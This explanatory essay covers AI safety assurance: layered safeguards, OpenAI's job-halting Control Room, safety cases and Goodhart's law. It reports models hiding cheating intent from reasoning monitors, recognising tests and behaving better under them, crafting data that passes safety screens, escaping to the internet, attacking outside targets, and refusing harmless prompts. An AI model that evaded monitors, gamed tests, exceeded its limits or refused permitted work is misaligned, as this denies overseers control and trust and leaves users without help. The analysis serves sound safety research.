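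An attacker can combine small disclosures to work out confidential information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities, enough to determine most salaries to the nearest euro. Developers can limit the number of such answers about each file, but the limit must apply across all the agent's conversations, or an attacker can get around it by starting a new one.

Declassification can leak secrets in similar ways. Suppose a company lets the agent tell managers a team's total salary bill, but not individual salaries. The agent reports €412,000 in May and €467,000 in June, after one person has joined. If nothing else has changed, a manager who receives both messages can work out that the newcomer earns €55,000, even though both messages were authorised and neither states that salary. The company could prohibit reporting totals for groups that differ by one person, but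 recipients may also combine a total with facts they learned elsewhere, which the agent's software cannot track.

The chatbot's developer faces the same problem with answers about biology, because no label identifies which individually harmless answers together provide real help. A filter outside the model does not solve this if it is also a learned classifier, so developers combine several imperfect safeguards.

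### Layers of protection and shared causes

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a combination, which includes training the model to behave well, running it in isolated environments, blocking harmful actions and monitoring. The layers' combined protection depends on how often they fail on the same occasion.

Suppose two layers each fail once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the layer has to prevent harm. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 1,000 × 1,000, or one million. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both, that cause alone produces a joint failure once in 10,000 demands:

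0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

Coincidences between the remaining failures add less than one in a million to the chance that both layers fail. The shared cause therefore makes the pair fail about 100 times as often as it would if the layers were independent.

| Arrangement | All layers fail together |
|---|---|
| Two layers, no shared cause | 1 in 1 million |
| Two layers, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
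| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared by all three | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, each ten times as reliable, a tenth shared | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Two layers, a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 91,000 |

A third layer adds almost no protection if the same cause defeats it too. Reducing the share of failures common to the first two layers from a tenth to a hundredth helps nearly as much as making both of them ten times as reliable.

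A second language model that screens the office agent's incoming mail may add little protection, because the same hidden instruction may work on both models. The check on labels and recipients usually fails for other reasons, such as a missing label, but that would also defeat a second filter that reads the same labels. Engineers therefore look for layers that use different information and work in different ways.

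Testing each layer separately does not reveal causes of failure that the layers share. Testing the pair directly would take three million trials without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million. Fewer trials are needed if testers collect inputs that have already defeated one layer and give them to the other. If the second layer stops every one of 300 such inputs, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the first layer also fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the pair fails at most about once in 100,000. This estimate does not cover an attacker who designs inputs to defeat both layers at once.

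A layer may also be missing without anyone knowing. In 2026, developers believed some test environments were isolated when they were connected to the internet.

### A time limit for halting a job

When other layers fail, a company may need to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks the jobs running models on the company's research computers. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

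To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's identity to OpenAI's Control Room, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The refusal can be delayed because the system stores permissions temporarily instead of checking them afresh each time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests by default. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

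An engineer could write the requirement as "After a stop order, the job shall receive no model output later than 35 seconds." This defines a clear start, a clear end and a time limit, and testers don't have to judge whether the output was harmful. They could stop 3,000 jobs at random moments and time the last output from each. If none exceeded the limit, they would have 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 1,000 takes too long under similar conditions. They could also switch off Control Room during a test to confirm that output stops. Engineers can also use analysis to support the limit, since the longest delay depends on how long a stored permission remains valid.

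The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor triggers the halt. When an alert goes to staff, the run stops if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which describes the arrangements OpenAI announced in August 2026. If staff use all 30 minutes, the 35 seconds are about 2% of the time from alert to halt. Monitoring also takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

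A time limit on stopping a system has no effect until someone notices the problem. In September 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an agent had reached the internet from a training environment and run for two and a half hours. A 35-second limit would have helped only after someone had decided to stop the agent.

Stopping a model's output does not undo what it has already done. A program it started on another computer may keep running, and nobody can recall a file it emailed to a stranger. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a model could also write 3,500 more tokens, enough for several emails, before the limit expired. The office agent therefore still needs the check on recipients, which acts before a message leaves.

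## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A proof about the office agent's mail filter holds only if the labels on files are correct, and an audit of the labels does not test whether messages can bypass the filter. Engineers combine such results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces now use them too.

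Aviation shows why a system can pass verification and still be dangerous. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed. They trace the accidents to validation, where engineers missed a hazard or wrote a requirement that did not remove it. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger that one faulty sensor could make the flight-control software act on false data.

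### A short case for the office agent

A safety case makes a top-level claim about the system and its setting. Engineers divide this claim into sub-claims, explain why it follows from them, and attach evidence to each one. They also record defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim or a step in the reasoning might be wrong.

For the office agent, the top claim could be: "At this company, where email is the agent's only outgoing channel and 1% of incoming messages contain a hidden instruction, the agent sends recruitment material to an unlisted address in fewer than one in 100,000 outgoing messages." The evidence below is invented.

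| Sub-claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks every message that carries material labelled "recruitment" to an unlisted address | A machine-checked proof about the filter's code | Proof |
| The agent tries to send recruitment material to an unlisted address in fewer than 1 in 100 messages | 300 test messages without an attempt | Measurement |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 recruitment files have a missing or wrong label | A random audit of 3,000 files that found no errors | Measurement |
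| No message can leave without passing through the filter | Two security engineers' review of the agent's tools and network access | Expert judgement |
| Attempted leaks involve mislabelled files no more often than the audit would suggest | The same engineers' assessment of what attackers ask for | Expert judgement |

If all five sub-claims are true, a leak can happen only when the agent tries to send a mislabelled file. The agent tries to send a file in fewer than one in 100 messages, and fewer than one in 1,000 of those attempts involve a mislabelled file. Multiplying the two rates gives a leak rate below one in 100,000 messages, a limit that neither measurement could support alone.

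The multiplication depends on the last sub-claim, which is easy to overlook. Bloomfield and Rushby call a condition of this kind a side-claim, and they list such conditions separately because much of the remaining doubt often lies there. A reviewer might record the defeater that scanned documents often arrive without labels and an attacker may ask for exactly those. The developers could respond by making the database withhold every unlabelled file from the agent and proving that it does. Some scans might still have the wrong label, so the developers would have to audit the scans separately or accept that residual risk.

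Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what was measured from the useful claim engineers draw from it. The testers measured no attempted leaks in 300 test messages. The useful claim is about real messages, so engineers need a reason to think that the test mail resembles real mail. For conventional software, engineers can often cite an established theory of what a type of test shows. Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories.

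To judge how much a measured result E supports a useful claim C, they suggest measures such as this one, from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The earlier red team's failed campaign cut the odds that a model was unsafe by a factor of nine, so the ratio for the claim that the model was safe is nine. A ratio near one means that the evidence hardly changes the odds that the claim is true, however much work went into collecting it.

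### How doubt accumulates

A case can be weak even when each of its sub-claims looks well supported. Suppose the top claim needs ten sub-claims, and assessors are 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Without independence, the only guaranteed figure is:

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

This minimum applies when no two sub-claims would ever be false together, so the ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%. If instead a single cause would make all ten false, and they could only be false together, the chance that all are true would be 95%. To guarantee 95% for the whole case, assessors would need 99.5% confidence in each sub-claim.

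A team can also use this calculation to decide where to work next. Suppose the office agent's assessors are 99% confident in the sub-claim with the proof, 95% in each of the two measured ones and 90% in each of the two that rest on expert judgement. The doubts add up to 31%, so the assessors can be at least 69% confident that all five are true. Removing the doubt about the proof would raise this to 70%. Halving the doubt about both expert judgements would raise it to 79%, so the engineers should spend their time on the network review and on attackers' habits.

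Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both formulas, multiplying confidences or adding doubts, as general methods, but withdrew that advice in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Both formulas give lower and lower confidence towards the top of an argument, almost regardless of what the argument is. They also treat every extra sub-claim as another thing that could be wrong, even when it is meant to support an existing one.

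Suppose engineers check a program by testing it and also by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Either method alone would justify 95% confidence that the program has no serious fault. Multiplying the two figures gives about 90%, which wrongly implies that the second check made the program less trustworthy. If the two methods miss faults independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 5% and confidence rises to 99.75%, but if they miss the same faults, it stays at 95%. In the newer method, engineers therefore consider why a step has several sub-claims before combining their probabilities. Adding the doubts is still appropriate for the office agent, because the argument for its safety fails if any of the five sub-claims is false.

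Some safety researchers distrust all such figures because they look more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. But verbal estimates can mislead too, as when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

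Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach Assurance 2.0. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess a case by its logic, by open challenge, by the risks that remain and, last, by probability. Each step of the argument should be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its sub-claims are. Reviewers then look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), and the developers must refute each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the verdict. That standard is realistic for a mail filter of a few hundred lines, but it is hard to see how a chatbot could meet it while people keep finding new ways round its safeguards.

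Defeaters also offer a simpler measure of progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters and the total, such as 19|20. The score does not show how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A case would get 19|20 whether the unresolved defeater was a missing signature or an unguarded route out of the network, and a team could improve its score by listing and resolving trivial doubts.

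Few practitioners use Assurance 2.0 so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. The paper tries the method on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to the paper, the method should be useful for comparing cases even if it cannot produce an absolute probability that the top claim is true.

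### Trust in parts that people understand

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the strongest arguments explain why a failure cannot happen. Their example is the fear that a nuclear power station might explode like an atomic bomb. A designer can argue that the core does not contain enough fissile material to do so. That is much stronger than admitting that it does and calculating that a meltdown is unlikely to bring the material together in the wrong way.

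Such explanations require people to know how the critical parts of a system work, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes this knowledge a condition of high confidence. Because nobody has this knowledge of a large neural network, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) advises engineers to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and to put conventional software around them. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to pursue "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", and they regard aligning an opaque model (making it reliably pursue its developers' intentions) as an intractable problem.

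This advice fits the office agent well, because the case above relies on the filter and depends little on the model behaving well. It also works for the car's following distance when the sensors are reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is harder to follow when a language model performs most of the task, since checking its output will probably take more AI. They ask for checkers that differ from the model and are demonstrably more reliable. The chatbot's developers would have to demonstrate this for a classifier that recognises dangerous biology, so they would again face the difficulty of testing for rare events.

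In 2024 they complained that none of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or layered protection. At least one company, OpenAI, now describes several layers of protection around its models.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

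According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover three safeguards: training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. Another team member looks for flaws in the documentation, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published the guidelines.

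In November, OpenAI set out separate safeguards for research, for use by its own staff and for public release. This separation suits a safety case, because a claim about a model in an isolated test environment does not carry over to a model that employees use with real files.

An outsider can check whether a dissent report exists and whether the team answered it, but the report's quality depends on how freely its writer can object. In their October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that OpenAI's recent dismissal of them had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. All three had worked on safety at the company, and Wang had co-led its safety-case programme. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. Their wider argument, that staff need to work closely with outside experts, would hold even if OpenAI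 had good reasons to dismiss them, because a reviewer whom the company can dismiss is not fully independent.

### What safety engineers object to

Researchers who propose safety cases for frontier AI often cite their success in other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this record supports the proposal only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it. They find that the AI literature has mostly adopted the name and the diagrams without the methods.

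Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature instead describes an argument that a developer assembles from test results when a finished model is about to go on sale. Feakins and colleagues compare this to declaring an aircraft engine safe because it did not fail in tests. Engine makers do run tests, but they also rely on a record of design decisions that made failure less likely. For a chatbot, the equivalent record would explain what the developers removed from the training data, which training methods they rejected and why.

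They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published outline attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without reasoning to connect them. The office agent's case would have the same fault if it used 300 clean test messages as proof of a one-in-100,000 limit. Other work divides the case into separate ones for stages such as pretraining, so nobody examines how decisions at one stage affect the next.

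Another problem is that some of this work counts only catastrophes as harm, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under this definition, a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage passes the threshold. In established practice it would be a hazard from the start, and the severity of the possible harm would affect how much effort the developers put into controlling it.

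This criticism is right about what a case should contain, but it overstates how much a record of design decisions can prove about a language model. An engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade changes the chance of a fracture, but a chatbot developer who removes virology papers from the training data has to test the trained model to find out what difference it made. In Feakins and colleagues' own example, developers cannot remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, so they add training from human feedback and training to reason about safety rules, then leave the remaining risk for a named person to accept. The example includes no failure rate for any of these steps, so that person would have little basis for a decision.

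OpenAI's guidelines meet the complaint about timing in part, because they apply while the company is still training the model.

### The Nimrod and the search for counter-evidence

Safety engineers had serious doubts about safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. In the previous few years, the manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified this danger.

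*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they set out to document its safety instead of investigating it. They left many hazards unresolved. Examining the duct properly could have prevented the accident.

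Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and a safety case encourages it because its writers begin with the conclusion. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar objection to frontier safety cases, arguing that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

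Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod safety case already had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. A reviewer therefore needs the time, access and incentive to find faults, as well as a separate employer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that, as part of the review, someone write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. For the office agent, the counter-case's top claim would be "The agent leaks recruitment files", and its author would search for unguarded routes and mislabelled scans. Developers can also organise the main case this way from the start, by listing how the system could be unsafe and trying to refute each possibility. OpenAI's dissent report applies the same idea.

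These measures answer much of the objection about bias. Someone whose job is to find the dangerous duct is more likely to look at it than someone who has to document that the aircraft is safe. The measures are less effective against hazards that neither side thinks of, and a company can treat dissent reports as a formality too. One way to check is to count how often dissent reports lead to a change in the system or a delay. If they never do, the reviewers are probably not finding much.

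### Verification or judgement

Some parts of a safety case can be verified in the strict sense. For the office agent, a proof checker confirms that the filter's code meets its specification. No proof checker can confirm that the engineers found every route out of the network or that they understand what attackers will ask for. The top claim also depends on these points, so accepting it requires judgement.

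According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a finished case should state how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that assessment. An acceptance criterion therefore needs a figure for each. If the company requires fewer than one leak in 100,000 messages, with 95% confidence, the office agent's case does not pass, because its argument supports that rate with a guaranteed confidence of only 69%.

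The confidence required depends on the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm a wrong decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether people could reverse it. A company that discovers a leak can switch off its office agent the same day, but a developer who releases a model for download cannot recall the copies, so the decision to release needs much stronger evidence.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to assess whether companies comply with future regulation. Inspectors could verify that a developer had written a case, covered every hazard on its register and answered an independent reviewer's objections. They would still have to judge whether the argument was good enough, and the law would have to specify whether their judgement or the developer's was final.

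## What happens when developers optimise for the requirement

Once inspectors or company leaders base a decision on a measured result, developers have a reason to improve that result, whether or not doing so reduces the risk. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, while advising the Bank of England. The money supply had tracked spending fairly well, but the link weakened when central banks tried to use it to control spending. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

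A chatbot that refuses more requests for weapons advice usually gives attackers less help, so the refusal rate is a reasonable measure at first. When developers or training processes optimise for it, they make whichever changes raise it most easily. Some of those changes, such as fitting the chatbot to the wording of the test prompts, do nothing to stop an attacker. A measure can stop reflecting the risk because a developer picks a version that scored well by chance, because training teaches the system to evade the violation detector, or because the system behaves differently under test.

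### Choosing the version that scored best

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a chatbot and tests each on 500 harmful requests. Ten versions answer 0.5% of such requests and ten answer 1.5%, but the testers do not know this. They release the version that gave the fewest harmful answers in the test.

One of the better versions has about an 8% chance of a perfect score (0.995⁵⁰⁰). With ten of them, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is:

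1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 57%

On average, the winner gives 0.46 harmful answers in the test, a rate of about 0.09%. In use it will almost certainly answer 0.5% of harmful requests, more than five times its score. The company still chose well, because an average version would have answered 1%, but publishing the winning score as the chatbot's failure rate would be a mistake. If the company tests the winner again on 500 fresh requests, it can expect 2.5 harmful answers, which matches the true rate of 0.5%.

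Testing several versions of a system and choosing one that passes also undermines pass-or-fail tests. A system that answers one harmful request in 100 has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test described earlier. If a company tests 20 versions with this failure rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real figure would be lower, but readers still need to know how many versions the company tested.

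### Training against the detector

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 4,500 of the careless chatbot's 5,000 harmful answers. Suppose the developers train the chatbot until the classifier flags nothing. At best, the 4,500 flagged answers disappear and the 500 that the classifier missed remain.

But the training penalises only what the classifier detects. If half of the 4,500 answers disappear and the other half take a form the classifier misses, 2,750 harmful answers remain. Testers who still assume that the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers will conclude that none remain. Its sensitivity on this chatbot has fallen to zero, so the usual correction for detector errors no longer works.

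*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without revealing that intention in its reasoning.

The same can happen when a company screens training data. In an October 2026 stress test at Anthropic, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues told the company's model Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts. Passing a screen is therefore weak evidence that data is safe when its supplier can keep trying. Because this was a deliberate attack on a small model, it does not show how often ordinary data passes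 a screen and still causes misalignment.

Developers can also fit a system to a test without meaning to. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of OpenAI's latest flagship model. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The fix may well generalise, but results on new requests would be better evidence of that than a perfect score on the benchmark that prompted it. Variants with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout the testing.

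### A limit met only under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a precise, measurable requirement. The US limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the authorities measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. The company's software used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to recognise the test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. In 2015, US regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

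Engineers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, so it was achievable.

The emissions limit was precise, but it applied to a car on rollers, while the public needed clean exhaust on the road. US law covered this gap by separately banning "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving. A laboratory test alone cannot verify compliance with that ban, because testers have to compare the car's behaviour in the laboratory with its behaviour on the road.

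### Models that recognise tests

AI models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on its November models, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

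OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. The rate has not risen steadily between models. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo found a rate of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model between the two, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two figures for GPT-5.5, 27.7% and 43%, also show how much the rate depends on the test.

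In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo considers GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

A simple model shows how much recognition could distort a result. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share m of the situations that it treats as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate is:

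(1 − r) × m

If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its true failure rate is twice the measured rate when it recognises half the tests, and 100 times the measured rate when it recognises 99% of them. Test results can therefore still be useful when the system recognises a moderate share of tests, unless it mainly recognises the ones that would have revealed its worst behaviour. Testers also have to know what share it recognises, and OpenAI warns that models' reasoning about oversight may not remain visible in what they write.

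*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures the effect directly, using a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings tentative, and this comparison used a single task, but the method is good because only the model's information about the test changed.

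Developers seldom publish such comparisons. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. A judge linked recognition of the test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

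Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often suspected that it was in a simulation, and if it attacked only because it correctly judged that the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits.

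### Needless refusals and paired requirements

A developer who aims only at a high refusal rate is likely to produce a model that also refuses harmless requests. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the prompts outright. The problem persisted in the 2026 biology tests described earlier.

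When attackers are rare, a stricter filter can turn away many legitimate users for each attack it stops. The earlier risk budget was based on ten malicious attempts a day. If a million people a day ask the same chatbot legitimate questions about biology, raising their refusal rate by one percentage point turns away another 10,000 people to stop at most ten attempts.

A second requirement can penalise needless refusals. For example, a system might have to refuse at least 99% of hazardous requests and at most 5% of legitimate ones. A system that cannot distinguish the two kinds of request refuses the same share of each, so no filter setting satisfies both limits.

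US rules on child-resistant packaging pair a safety requirement with a usability requirement. At least 85% of young children in a test must fail to open the package, or 80% after a demonstration, and at least 90% of adults must be able to open it. For years the adult panel excluded anyone over 45. Many older people struggled with the caps and left them off, which put the medicine within children's reach. In the 1990s regulators changed the panel to adults aged 50 to 70. Pairing requirements therefore helps only if the second test includes the people whom the first requirement burdens.

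OpenAI measures how safely its chatbots handle harmful requests and how helpful they are with legitimate ones. It reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The company also checks for excessive caveats. Without this check, a chatbot could replace refusals with answers too vague to use.

### Changing tests, real use and outside testers

Developers can make a test harder to prepare for by keeping it secret or replacing it often. OpenAI built several tests only after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra. In one, where an agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Results from new tests like these are better evidence than a score on a familiar test. OpenAI also replaced a hacking benchmark on which the model had scored 100%, in case the answers had leaked into the training data.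 The new version used 20 flaws that had been disclosed more recently, according to OpenAI's account of the model's development.

Other results in the system card are easier to doubt. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside content, up from 96.23%, but the attacks came from the same automated approach that OpenAI uses in training. Half of OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) came from an attacker that was not used in training.

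Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of a hidden test, and the test stops being independent once developers repeatedly change the model in response to its results. New questions also don't prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested.

Measuring performance in actual use deals with that problem more directly. Since 2017, the European Union has required road tests with portable instruments for new types of car. At first, it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, because conditions vary and the instruments are less accurate. Regulators accepted a less precise measurement because it was harder to fake.

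OpenAI approximates real use by replaying past conversations. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model write that turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The simulation was realistic but could be distinguished from real runs. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original records. When tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. The monitor's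 reliance on the models' written reasoning is a more serious weakness, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reveals less incriminating information there than its predecessor. Some of the drop in flags may therefore reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

Records from live use avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they are available only after any harm has happened. They are more useful for frequent, minor failures than for a single catastrophic one.

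The Volkswagen case shows how much it can matter that independent testers have no product to defend. The university's engineers could also drive ordinary cars without the maker's cooperation, but people who test an AI model before release depend on the developer for access and time. Their findings may also guide last-minute changes to the model, so they need to keep some tests back for the final version.

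### Prescribing a design, a result or a process

How developers can game a safety rule depends partly on what the rule prescribes. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer distinguished three types of rule in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The table applies them to the office agent.

| What the rule prescribes | Example | What an inspector can verify | How a company can game it |
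|---|---|---|---|
| A design | Every outgoing message must pass through a filter that checks recipients | The filter is present and nothing bypasses it | Approve so many recipients that the filter blocks almost nothing |
| A result | Fewer than one leak per 100,000 messages | The leak rate under stated conditions | Make the agent behave well only in those conditions |
| A management process | The company must analyse how leaks could happen, plan controls and review them | The analysis exists and staff followed the plan | Produce documents that change nothing |

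Coglianese and Lazer argued that a design rule suits similar companies that can all use a known remedy. Compliance is easy to inspect, but the rule can prevent a company from using a better remedy. A rule about results lets companies choose their method, but it works only if regulators can measure the results at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer favoured a rule about how companies manage risk where companies differ and results are hard to measure.

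The chatbot's biological risk fits the last description, which helps explain why SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice rely mostly on frameworks that companies write for themselves. There is some evidence that such rules can work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that US factories cut their toxic releases more in states that required them to plan for pollution prevention than elsewhere. But a process can also produce paperwork without finding the hazard, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

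Combining the rule types can also offset the weaknesses of each. For the office agent, a regulator could require the filter, a measured leak rate and a review of every leak. A company that approved too many recipients would then risk failing the leak test, and one that prepared only for the test would still have the filter.

### The case for an imperfect target

Some people conclude from Goodhart's law that regulators should avoid numerical targets. Others argue that developers always optimise for something, and without a stated safety target it may be sales or users' approval. A stated target at least gives outsiders something to check. Because the law set a limit on emissions, the university's engineers could show that Volkswagen's cars exceeded it. If the law had required only "reasonably clean" exhaust, the company could have argued for years about what "reasonably" meant.

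Recent experiments support this view. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without reducing general ability. They studied ten kinds of failure, including deception and giving way to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. This addresses Kaur's condition that passing any safety test should be evidence of a real safety property and not of having learned to pass.

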